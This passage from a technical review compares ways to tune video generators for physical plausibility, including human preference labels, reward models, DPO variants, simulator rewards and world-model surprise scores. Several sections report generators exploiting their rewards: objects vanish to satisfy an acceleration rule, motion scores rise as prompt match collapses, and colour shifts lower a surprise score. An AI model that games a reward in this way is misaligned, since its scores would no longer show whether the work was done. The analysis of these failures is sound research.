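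L = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Two failed clips don't count as a tie, since one may be much worse than the other.

Lian and colleagues suggest that ties are appropriate for a quality only if two clips that both pass are practically equal, rather than both merely clearing some threshold. By this standard, ties seem poorly suited to physical plausibility. Raters might pass both a correct fall and one at two-thirds of Earth's gravity, and the loss would then train the reward model to score them alike.

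### Pass or fail instead of better or worse

Lian and colleagues had annotators judge clips one at a time because comparisons gave noisier labels. When five annotators tried both methods, they agreed on 77.3% of pass-or-fail verdicts but only 54.7% of comparisons. Much of this gap arises because comparisons had more possible answers. The published figures imply that guessing would produce about 55% agreement on verdicts and 30% on comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was still higher for verdicts, but by a smaller margin (0.49 versus 0.35).

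This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose reward models were better when trained on comparisons than on scores. But their scores ran from 1 to 5, and choosing among five scores is harder than deciding pass or fail.

To train on pass-or-fail labels, Lian and colleagues pair each passed clip with a failed one, often from a different prompt. Reward models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained on pairs from the same prompt. Pairing across prompts could still teach the reward model to give calm scenes higher scores, because a seated portrait is presumably easier to generate without physical errors than a somersault, and so would pass more often. Lian and colleagues don't report a test for this.

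### Why nearly still clips score well

In their survey, Li and colleagues argue that current rewards favor sharp, stable clips, which suppresses motion. They also argue that these rewards miss small physical errors, such as objects that slide or pass into each other.

The evidence cited for the loss of motion is Wu and colleagues' experiment and a method called VideoDPO. The experiment is good evidence because ordinary preference tuning reduced motion, and matching the motion of the two clips in each pair prevented most of the loss. Wu and colleagues also point to similar losses in two other projects that used different generators. VideoDPO is weaker evidence about raters because an automatic score for quality and prompt match, not a person, picks the better clip.

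The survey's table doesn't show how common the problem is, because it gives motion scores only after tuning. Three reward-tuned versions of the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 scored 52.8, 84.7 and 94.8, so low motion is evidently not inevitable. But Li and colleagues warn that the original papers used different prompts and settings.

A nearly still clip can score well on plausibility because most physical errors need movement. A cup standing on a table obeys Newton's laws. As a simple model, suppose visible faults occur at random and in proportion to movement. The probability that a clip has none is then

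P(no visible fault) = e^(−λm)

where m is the amount of movement relative to a normal clip, and λ is the average number of faults in a normal clip. If λ is 1, a normal clip has no faults 37% of the time, a clip with half the movement 61% of the time, and a clip with a tenth of the movement 90% of the time. A rater who penalizes faults and has no instruction to check whether anything happens will tend to favor the stillest clip.

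Liu and colleagues' guidelines discourage this by listing movement as one of the six points. Lian and colleagues' physics question doesn't mention movement. Their question about whether a clip matches its prompt would reveal a missing somersault, but their main tuning experiment used only the reward for physics and deformity. They don't report how much the tuned clips move.

Replacing human raters with automatic judges doesn't necessarily preserve motion. Wu and colleagues tuned the generator on automatic judges' labels for video pairs with matched motion. An automatic motion score fell from 0.680 to about 0.62, whether the labels came from the language model GPT o3 or the reward model VisionReward. With human labels on pairs made in the same way, it fell only to 0.652. The comparison isn't exact because the automatic judges labeled more pairs, but it shows that the loss of motion isn't unique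 to human labels.

Matching the motion also limits what a model can learn about physics from the labels. A falling ball should take about the same time to land in both clips, so raters never choose between a correct fall and a slow one.

### Errors that last less than a second

The survey's claim about missed errors is less well supported. Li and colleagues cite a physics benchmark, PhyGenBench, and three methods that add physical signals to tuning, but they don't report how often a reward model fails to detect sliding or interpenetration.

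Wu and colleagues' labels are more informative. In over 60% of the pairs that people labeled second by second, each clip won at least one segment, which a single label for the whole pair can't show. Wu and colleagues also measured how often automatic judges agreed with human labels on one-second segments and on whole clips, excluding ties.

| Judge | One-second segments | Whole clips |
|---|---|---|
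| Liu and colleagues' reward model | 71.9% | 59.7% |
| VisionReward | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT o3 | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT o3, voting over segments | 70.0% | 70.6% |

Voting over segments removed GPT o3's disadvantage on whole clips, so it could evidently detect many of the differences but missed them in longer clips. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may do better on long clips.

Liu and colleagues' reward model agreed with people on 73.6% of pairs in its own benchmark, but on 59.7% of Wu and colleagues' pairs. Pairs in the benchmark come from different generators, while both clips in Wu and colleagues' pairs come from the same one, as they usually do in tuning. The drop is consistent with the earlier concern that judges partly rely on recognizing which generator made a clip, although the two sets of labels also differ in other ways.

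### Higher rewards for worse clips

Liu and colleagues ran into reward hacking, also called reward exploitation, when they adapted DPO to their type of generator. The mathematics calls for a penalty that depends on the noise level t, which runs from 0 for a clean clip to 1 for pure noise:

β_t = β(1 − t)²

The penalty for drifting from the original model therefore almost disappears when noise is high. Liu and colleagues compared this version with one that kept β constant. The first three rows show how often their reward model scored the tuned generator's clip above the untuned generator's on one set of prompts. The last row is a separate automatic score, which was 84.4 for the untuned generator.

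| Measure | Shrinking penalty | Constant penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| Motion quality | 91.2% | 81.0% |
| Match to the prompt | 28.1% | 68.3% |
| VBench quality score | 81.5 | 84.2 |

The shrinking penalty won more often on motion quality, the only one of the three rewards whose guidelines mention physical law. A developer looking only at that score would have picked the version that Liu and colleagues rejected for reward hacking. Wu and colleagues note that the noisiest steps determine a clip's overall motion, which may be why weakening the penalty there affected the motion score so much.

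Lian and colleagues attribute exploitation to peaks in the reward. With the plain Bradley–Terry loss, a reward model can give a few passed clips very high scores because of some superficial feature, and GRPO then pushes the generator toward that feature. Training the reward model with ties between passed clips flattens these peaks. Reward models trained with and without ties agreed with the labels about equally often (78.3% and 77.6%), but tuning HunyuanVideo with them gave different results. Its score from Liu and colleagues' motion-quality model rose from −0.10 to 0.33 with ties and to 0.17 without them.

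A VBench-2.0 score for how faithfully clips depict people, including their anatomy, clothing and identity, also rose from 0.843 to 0.869 without ties and 0.900 with them. VBench-2.0 also has a physics score, but Lian and colleagues don't report it. They show examples in which their tuned generator makes fewer physical errors than one tuned on Liu and colleagues' motion score. Their reward model's 80.1% accuracy on clips from other generators covers physics and deformity together. A generator could probably achieve most of these gains by drawing better hands, without any change in how it depicts falling objects.

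The frame rate may also have been too low for tuning to correct falls. HunyuanVideo produced clips at eight frames per second during tuning. At that rate, a fall from one metre lasts about four frames under Earth's gravity and about five under half gravity, so the reward model had one extra frame to tell them apart.

### Physics scores before and after tuning

The most direct evidence would come from running a physics benchmark on the same generator before and after tuning on general human preferences. Liu et al., Wu et al. and Lian et al. all tuned on human labels or on rewards learned from them, but none reports such a comparison.

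Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*, report physics benchmarks before and after ordinary DPO, but no person chose the preferred clips. They started with a large public collection of videos and used vision-language models to keep only real footage. A language model then scored the captions for 17 physical phenomena, such as collisions and melting, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. The remaining 21,000 videos were the preferred clips. The untuned generator then made three videos from each caption, and the researchers used the one that looked most like the real video as the rejected clip.

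Their own method, PhysHPO, uses the same real videos but adds more specific comparisons. It includes rejected clips generated from prompts with missing words, and versions of the real video with the first and last frames replaced. It also compares the two clips' motion separately from their appearance, and pairs the real video with an altered caption that fits the rejected clip better.

Two sizes of the generator CogVideoX were tuned. VideoPhy's overall score is the percentage of clips that both match the prompt and pass its physics check.

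| Test | 2B, untuned | 2B, ordinary DPO | 2B, PhysHPO | 5B, untuned | 5B, ordinary DPO | 5B, PhysHPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPhy, overall | 18.6 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 45.9 |
| Solids with solids | 12.7 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 24.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| Solids with fluids | 21.9 | 19.2 | 24.7 | 53.1 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Fluids with fluids | 25.4 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| PhyGenBench, overall | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
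| VBench, quality | 82.5 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.7 |

Ordinary DPO barely changed the overall VideoPhy score. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 344 clips, so the gain is about two more successful clips for the small model and six for the large one, which could easily be chance. Each model also produced about four fewer successful clips of solids interacting with fluids. Ordinary DPO led to a clearer improvement on PhyGenBench.

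PhysHPO did better than ordinary DPO on every row, with the same real videos as preferred clips. When Chen and colleagues tested parts of the method on the larger model, whole-clip comparisons alone scored 41.9 on VideoPhy. Adding the altered first and last frames gave 43.6, adding the separate motion comparison gave 45.1, and adding the altered captions gave 45.9. These results suggest that how a method uses its pairs can matter as much for physics as whether it uses pairs at all.

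### Worse, unchanged or slower to improve

Preference tuning could make physics worse, leave it unchanged, or improve it less than it improves appearance. Users might complain of bad physics in all three cases, but only the first would mean that tuning had taught the generator false physics.

The evidence that tuning on human preferences makes physics worse is weak. The clearest harm in these experiments is the loss of motion, which omits events rather than making them violate physical law. The small drops for interactions between solids and fluids could be due to chance, and they come from a test without human labels.

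Ordinary DPO's overall VideoPhy scores are the best example of physics staying about the same after tuning. They show that training a model to prefer real footage to generated clips doesn't always improve its physics much, but they can't show what effect training on human raters' preferences would have had.

Liu and colleagues' results come closest to showing that physics improves less than appearance. With the constant penalty, their tuned generator beat the original on visual quality in 91% of cases and on motion quality in 81%. On another set of prompts, the figures were 93% and 69%. But physics is only one part of motion quality, and the same reward model labeled the training pairs and judged the results. PhysHPO, by contrast, improved more on the physics benchmarks than on VBench's quality score, although the scales aren't directly comparable.

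Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that physics can improve along with appearance. Ordinary DPO raised an automatic score from VisionReward, which combines stability, physics and whether objects keep their form, from 0.354 to 0.636. DenseDPO, which kept the original amount of motion, reached 0.632, so the gain probably didn't come only from clips moving less. But the score doesn't separate physics from stability, and VisionReward was trained on human preferences, so it may miss the same errors as the raters.

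None of these experiments isolates rater error as a cause of bad physics. Liu and colleagues changed the penalty, and Lian and colleagues changed the loss. Each change greatly altered the tuned generator, even though the underlying human labels stayed the same. Physics could therefore get worse after tuning because of the algorithm or the reward model rather than the raters. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the tuning twice on the same pairs, once with the raters' labels and once with labels corrected by measurement, and compare the effective gravity of falling balls before tuning and after each run.

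## Training on simulators, physical rules and real footage

Developers can also tune a generator without asking raters which clips are better. The training signal can come from a physical rule, a simulator, real footage, or a model that predicts what a video will show next. A score computed from a fixed rule or measurement is called a verifiable reward. These alternatives to raters avoid some of the raters' mistakes, but they have their own errors, which a generator can exploit.

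### A rule about acceleration

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, propose a method called NewtonRewards. They argue that neither people nor vision-language models can judge precisely how well a clip obeys a physical law, except when the violation is glaring. Their method covers five kinds of motion with constant acceleration: free fall, horizontal throws, parabolic throws, sliding up a ramp and sliding down one.

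The method replaces physical quantities with proxies that software can estimate from the frames. For velocity, it uses an optical-flow model's estimate of how far the content at each pixel moves between frames. For mass, it uses features, which are lists of numbers that describe what the frames show. These come from the encoder of V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos. The reasoning is that an object's appearance is a clue to its material, but the proxy is loose, since a hollow ball and a solid one can look the same.

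Under constant acceleration, velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next, so

φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1) = 0

where φ(t) is the optical flow at frame t. Speeds of 2, 5 and 8 pixels per frame satisfy this, because 8 − 10 + 2 = 0. The first term of the reward penalizes the square of any departure from zero. The second, the mass term, penalizes differences between the features of the generated clip and those of a simulated clip.

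A generator can satisfy the first term by making the object vanish, because with no motion the formula becomes 0 − 0 + 0 = 0. Objects did vanish when Le and colleagues left out the mass term. An empty scene may even score better than correct motion, because the flow model measures motion at fixed pixels. When a ball passes over a pixel, the flow there jumps from zero to the ball's speed and back, and the formula as written penalizes those jumps even if the ball accelerates correctly. The mass term keeps objects from vanishing because an empty frame has very different features from a simulated frame that shows the object.

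The rule also doesn't specify how large the acceleration should be, so a ball falling under half of Earth's gravity satisfies it as well as one falling under full gravity. Only the comparison with the simulated clip could correct the slower fall. The mass term therefore probably provides much of the physical supervision, and the method needs a simulated clip for each training scene. A correct landing also breaks the rule, because the object stops abruptly.

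Le and colleagues trained the generator Open-Sora on 50,000 simulated clips, then compared several rewards. They measured errors against simulated clips held back for testing. The last two rows use conditions outside the training range, including greater heights, faster motion, steeper ramps and friction changed by up to 25%.

| Reward | Position error | Overlap with the correct outline | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
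|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Both terms | 0.096 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 3.04 |
| Constant acceleration only | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Mass only | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.279 | 3.33 |
| None, new conditions | 0.130 | 0.100 | 0.423 | 6.15 |
| Both terms, new conditions | 0.121 | 0.103 | 0.382 | 5.16 |

The version that made objects vanish had the lowest acceleration error, so a developer who trusted that measurement alone would have chosen it. With both terms, position error fell by 12% under familiar conditions and 7% under new ones, but the tuned generator's error under new conditions was still larger than the untuned generator's under familiar ones. It is hard to say whether a viewer would notice a 12% difference.

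### Simulated falls

Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, studied a single event, an object hanging in mid-air in the first frame and then dropping. They tuned Open-Sora on 5,000 simulated drops, then tuned it further with rewards for matching the simulation. One reward measures how much the object's outline overlaps with the simulated one. The others compare optical flow and estimated depth.

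The test set consists of 361 videos of real drops. Each object hung from an invisible wire, and the clip starts at the object's release, so that it is at rest in the first frame.

| Training | Path error, real drops | Outline overlap, real drops | Path error, simulated drops of new objects | Outline overlap, simulated drops of new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
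| Simulated clips | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| Then outline reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| Then flow reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Then depth reward | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

The best of the other seven generators had a path error of 0.138 on the real drops. More than 90% of PISA's improvement on those drops came from training on simulated clips, before any rewards were used. The rewards then improved mostly what they measured and sometimes made other measures worse. For example, the flow reward improved the path but nearly halved the outline overlap for new simulated objects.

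Even with the flow reward, path error was three times as large on real drops as on simulated drops of new objects.

The gains shrank when Li and colleagues tested the generator outside its training range. It had trained on drops from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, 1 to 3 metres from the camera, and they tested heights up to 2.5 metres and distances up to 5 metres. The average error in landing time rose from 0.09 seconds inside the training range to 0.19 seconds outside it, about a quarter of the time a fall from 2.5 metres takes. Outline overlap fell from 0.155 to 0.049. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned a general law that combines gravity with perspective.

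They also tested whether the generator covers the full range of correct outcomes. In a single image, a nearby object just above the floor can look the same as a larger, more distant one higher up, so several fall times are correct. If every distance in a range is equally likely, so is every height in the corresponding range. Since height is ½gt², the probability density of a fall time t is proportional to t, so longer falls should be more common.

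Li and colleagues retrained the model on such ambiguous scenes and generated 128 clips from each of 50 images. Individual falls were consistent with a real height and distance, but for all 50 images the distribution of fall times differed significantly from the correct one. At this sample size, the test detects a gap of roughly 13 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions, so the mismatches weren't trivial. A rater who judges one clip at a time could not notice them.

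### Human movement in a simulator

*PhyMotion* (2026) applies a simulator to people. Software recovers a 3D body from each generated clip and transfers its movement to a human figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The simulator then calculates the joint torques and ground forces that the movement would require. The reward is the average of three scores:

1. **Kinematic.** The score falls if joints move too fast or bend too far, or if parts of the body pass through each other.
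2. **Contact.** The score falls if feet slide, sink into the ground or float, or if the body is off balance.
3. **Dynamic.** The score falls if the movement needs implausible torques, ground forces or effort.

Six annotators compared 1,200 pairs of clips on body structure, balance and natural movement. The reward matched about 80% of their choices, while earlier automatic measures mostly matched 50% to 66%. The pairs came from six generators, so part of this agreement may reflect which generator is better overall.

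*PhyMotion* also compares two copies of a generator, Causal Forcing, one tuned on the new reward and the other on Liu and colleagues' motion-quality reward, which they trained on human labels. The studies of preference tuning lacked such a comparison. The scores below are for the generator before tuning and after each run.

| Measure | Untuned | Tuned on the reward from human labels | Tuned on the simulator reward |
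|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic score | 0.927 | 0.916 | 0.982 |
| Contact score | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.809 |
| Dynamic score | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.988 |
| Liu and colleagues' motion quality | 1.241 | 1.549 | 1.313 |
| *VIDEOPHY* judge, physics | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.29 |
| Amount of motion | 0.631 | 0.570 | 0.411 |

Each run did best on its own reward, as expected. The reward learned from human labels left the body physics roughly unchanged, with neither clear harm nor much benefit. This is the most direct evidence so far of how such a reward affects physics that a simulator can check, but it comes from one generator and one kind of scene, and it doesn't separate errors in the labels from errors in the reward model.

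The simulator reward lowered motion by 35%, and by 55% in a second generator. As with ratings of plausibility, a person standing still would score almost perfectly. But the share of clips that the language model Gemini judged to fully perform the requested action rose from 13.9% to 21.5%, so the clips didn't simply freeze. People judged 8% of the clips too slow, up from 3%.

In a separate vote on 1,487 pairs, the tuned generator's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 68 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. But votes are a poor way to detect lost motion, because annotators slightly preferred clips with less motion (a rank correlation of −0.135). The vote also didn't include the generator tuned on human labels, so we don't know which tuned version people would prefer.

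### Preference pairs from real footage

PhysHPO's preference pairs set real clips against generated ones, so the generator might learn to imitate camera grain instead of motion. *RDPO* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by making both clips with the generator. For the winner, it adds noise to a real clip and has the generator remove it, which keeps some of the real motion. For the loser, the generator starts from pure noise. Wu and colleagues also made their pairs from partly noised real clips, but they had people choose the winner, whereas *RDPO* labels the pairs automatically.

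The labels are right only on average, so Qian and colleagues checked them by having people pick the more physically consistent clip in a sample of pairs. People agreed with the label more often when the winner had started from less noise. But the main training used winners that started 42 or 40 steps into a 50-step noising process, where much of the original motion is lost and the labels should be less reliable.

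They tuned LTX-Video, a small open generator, and tested it on Physics-IQ, the benchmark of filmed experiments.

| Training | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 24.40 |
| Further training on real clips | 24.63 |
| 1,000 pairs labelled by people | 24.70 |
| Automatic pairs | 24.71 |
| Automatic pairs and real clips | 25.21 |
| The same, after three rounds | 25.66 |

Qian and colleagues conclude from scores of 25.21 and 24.70 that automatic pairs can do better than human labels, but the higher score also includes further training on real clips. Without that training, 8,000 automatic pairs did no better than 1,000 human ones, although labelling the human pairs took about ten times as long as generating the automatic ones. All the gains are small on a scale where a second real take scores 100, and given the errors that Rädsch and colleagues found in the benchmark, differences of a few tenths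 of a point mean little.

Qian and colleagues evaluated a larger generator mainly by human votes. People preferred the tuned version on all four questions, with the largest margin on physical consistency. Qian and colleagues expect physical errors to become harder for annotators to spot as picture quality improves, which would make labels from real footage more valuable.

### Choosing the least surprising clip

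A generator's physics can also improve without any change to the generator. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, generate several clips for each prompt and keep the best one. They choose it with a latent world model, which predicts the features of upcoming frames and not their pixels. Their method, WMReward, gives V-JEPA 2 eight frames of a clip and has it predict the features of the next eight. The surprise score is

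surprise = 1 − cos(predicted features, actual features)

averaged over the clip. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction, so a perfect prediction gives a surprise of zero.

Picking the least surprising of N clips changes the generator's output distribution to

p_selected(x) ∝ p(x) · F(x)^(N−1)

where F(x) is the share of the generator's clips that are more surprising than x. With 16 clips, one that beats 90% of the others keeps about a fifth of the weight of the very best clip, and an average one keeps almost none.

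On Physics-IQ, this raised the generator MAGI-1's score from 29.8 to 36.6 when it started from an image, and Sora 2's from 42.3 to 46.4. Small vision-language models used as selectors hardly helped and sometimes lowered the score. Yuan and colleagues also tried steering noise removal with the surprise score, which took five times as long per clip and made almost no difference by itself. Combining steering with selection raised MAGI-1's score from 55.2 to 62.0 when it continued a three-second video.

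Five annotators compared clips made by the combined method with ordinary ones and voted separately on physics, visual quality and prompt match. The table shows how often the combined method's clips won, excluding ties.

| Generator and prompts | Physics | Visual quality | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1, Physics-IQ | 58.7% | 57.1% | 64.9% |
| vLDM, Physics-IQ | 54.8% | 58.8% | 53.2% |
| MAGI-1, *VIDEOPHY* | 69.6% | 66.7% | 51.4% |
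| vLDM, *VIDEOPHY* | 62.0% | 58.1% | 46.7% |

(The published table labels these as the figures that count ties as half a win, but the labels must be swapped. Counting ties that way always brings a result closer to 50%, and these are the figures further from it.)

The two sets of figures imply that annotators saw no difference in physics in roughly 35% to 53% of pairs. The new clips won most of the remaining votes in all four tests, but only the 69.6% result is clearly above chance on its own. Visual quality also improved about as much as physics. The selector may simply have chosen better clips overall, or annotators may have let a good picture influence their physics vote. Asking about physics and visual quality separately doesn't settle which explanation is right, for the same reason that separate rating scales don't.

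According to an automatic judge, the share of MAGI-1's *VIDEOPHY* clips that matched their prompts fell from 54.4% to 44.8%, a drawback that the votes barely showed. The surprise score ignores the prompt, so a predictable clip that skips the requested event can be selected. Yuan and colleagues also found that selection often failed to fix sudden events, such as a match igniting a balloon, and more complex ones, such as reflections and siphons.

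### The surprise score as a judge

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested a similar V-JEPA 2 score on simulated clips of a ball falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. In some clips the ball stopped at platform height, which is correct only above the platform, and in others it kept falling, which is correct only above the opening.

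On average, the score was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it, so a ball passing through a solid platform scored as less surprising than one landing on it. Hristov and colleagues then chose one cut-off to separate possible from impossible clips and applied it to new scenes. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on possible and impossible clips) was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 80.7% for the opening and 27.1% for the platform, where the cut-off classified every correct landing as impossible.

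*WMReward*'s gains are compatible with this failure because a selector only has to rank clips generated from the same prompt. Many faults in generated video are flickers, jumps and sudden changes of shape, which are hard to predict, so the score should help against them. It may do little against a smooth, predictable error, such as a ball that falls steadily but too slowly, which raters also tend to accept. *PHYPROBE* included a V-JEPA surprise score among the judges it compared and reports beating earlier methods on most sets of pairs.

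Hristov and colleagues also found that changing the color of a whole clip could lower its error, even though the physics stayed the same. A score that responds to color can reward a generator for changing the color.

### Subtracting the effect of the scene

*SPAR*, from November 2026, tries to remove the part of the surprise score that comes from a scene's appearance. It repeats a clip's first and middle frames to make two frozen clips, then calculates

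reward = surprise of the frozen clips − surprise of the real clip

Suppose a nearly still clip has a surprise of 0.10 and its frozen versions average 0.12, while a livelier clip has a surprise of 0.20 and its frozen versions average 0.30. WMReward picks the still clip because its surprise is lower. SPAR rewards the difference between the two figures, so it picks the livelier clip, which scores 0.10 against 0.02. In one test with a prompt for a rotating statue, WMReward chose a clip in which the statue barely moved, and SPAR chose one in which it turned.

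The full method also gives extra weight to the parts of the frame with the largest errors, reduces the effect of brief peaks, and compares predictions from longer and shorter histories. Each method chose from the same three MiniMax-H3 clips per prompt.

| Selection | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | *VIDEOPHY-2*, hard prompts | Human rating of plausibility (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.6 | 62.1 | 59.8 | 3.66 |
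| WMReward | 42.9 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 4.00 |
| SPAR | 44.5 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 4.08 |

Pairing each clip with another clip's frozen frames lowered all three benchmark scores, so the correction depends on the clip's own appearance. The advantage over WMReward is less certain, because the two methods scored nearly the same on Physics-IQ (31.6 and 31.7) with Wan 2.2 as the generator and three clips per prompt.

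The human ratings come from 20 questionnaires covering 15 scenes, with 120 ratings per method. People rated the clips chosen by either method above randomly chosen ones, but the 0.08-point difference between the two methods is too small to mean much. Raters scored event completion separately and were told to ignore sharpness, so their ratings test physics better than an overall vote would.

Selection can't fix an error that every candidate shares, as *SPAR* acknowledges, and preference labels have the same limit.

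### What human votes can validate

Each source of training signal has a drawback. A rule can be exact, but NewtonRewards' rule covers only constant acceleration and still needs simulated clips to keep the object in view. Simulators can supply correct motion for many more events, but PISA's results were worse on real drops and at unfamiliar heights. Real footage has neither problem, but an automatic label can reward any feature of the footage, not just its physics. Learned predictors apply to almost any clip, including water and smoke, but they measure how predictable a video is, which depends only partly on physics.

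Le et al. and Li et al. evaluated their results with measurements, while the other four projects also used human votes. Votes can show that an improvement is visible and that tuning hasn't ruined something the measurements don't cover, but they are much weaker evidence that motion has become correct.

Suppose a new reward corrects every fall from half of Earth's gravity to full gravity. At the rates La Scaleia and colleagues measured in virtual reality, raters would prefer the corrected clip in only about 58% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. So even completely removing a twofold error would produce a modest margin, about the size of those in Yuan and colleagues' study. A smaller correction, from three-quarters of Earth's gravity to full gravity, might not show up in the ratings at all. If viewers expect water to be sluggish, a reward that made splashes correct could even lose votes.

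Physical measurements miss different faults than human raters do. In Le and colleagues' tests, the version with the lowest acceleration error made objects vanish, which any viewer would notice immediately. A developer who tunes a model on physical rewards therefore needs both human ratings and physical measurements, and the measurements should be ones that the reward didn't use, such as the landing times of real drops.
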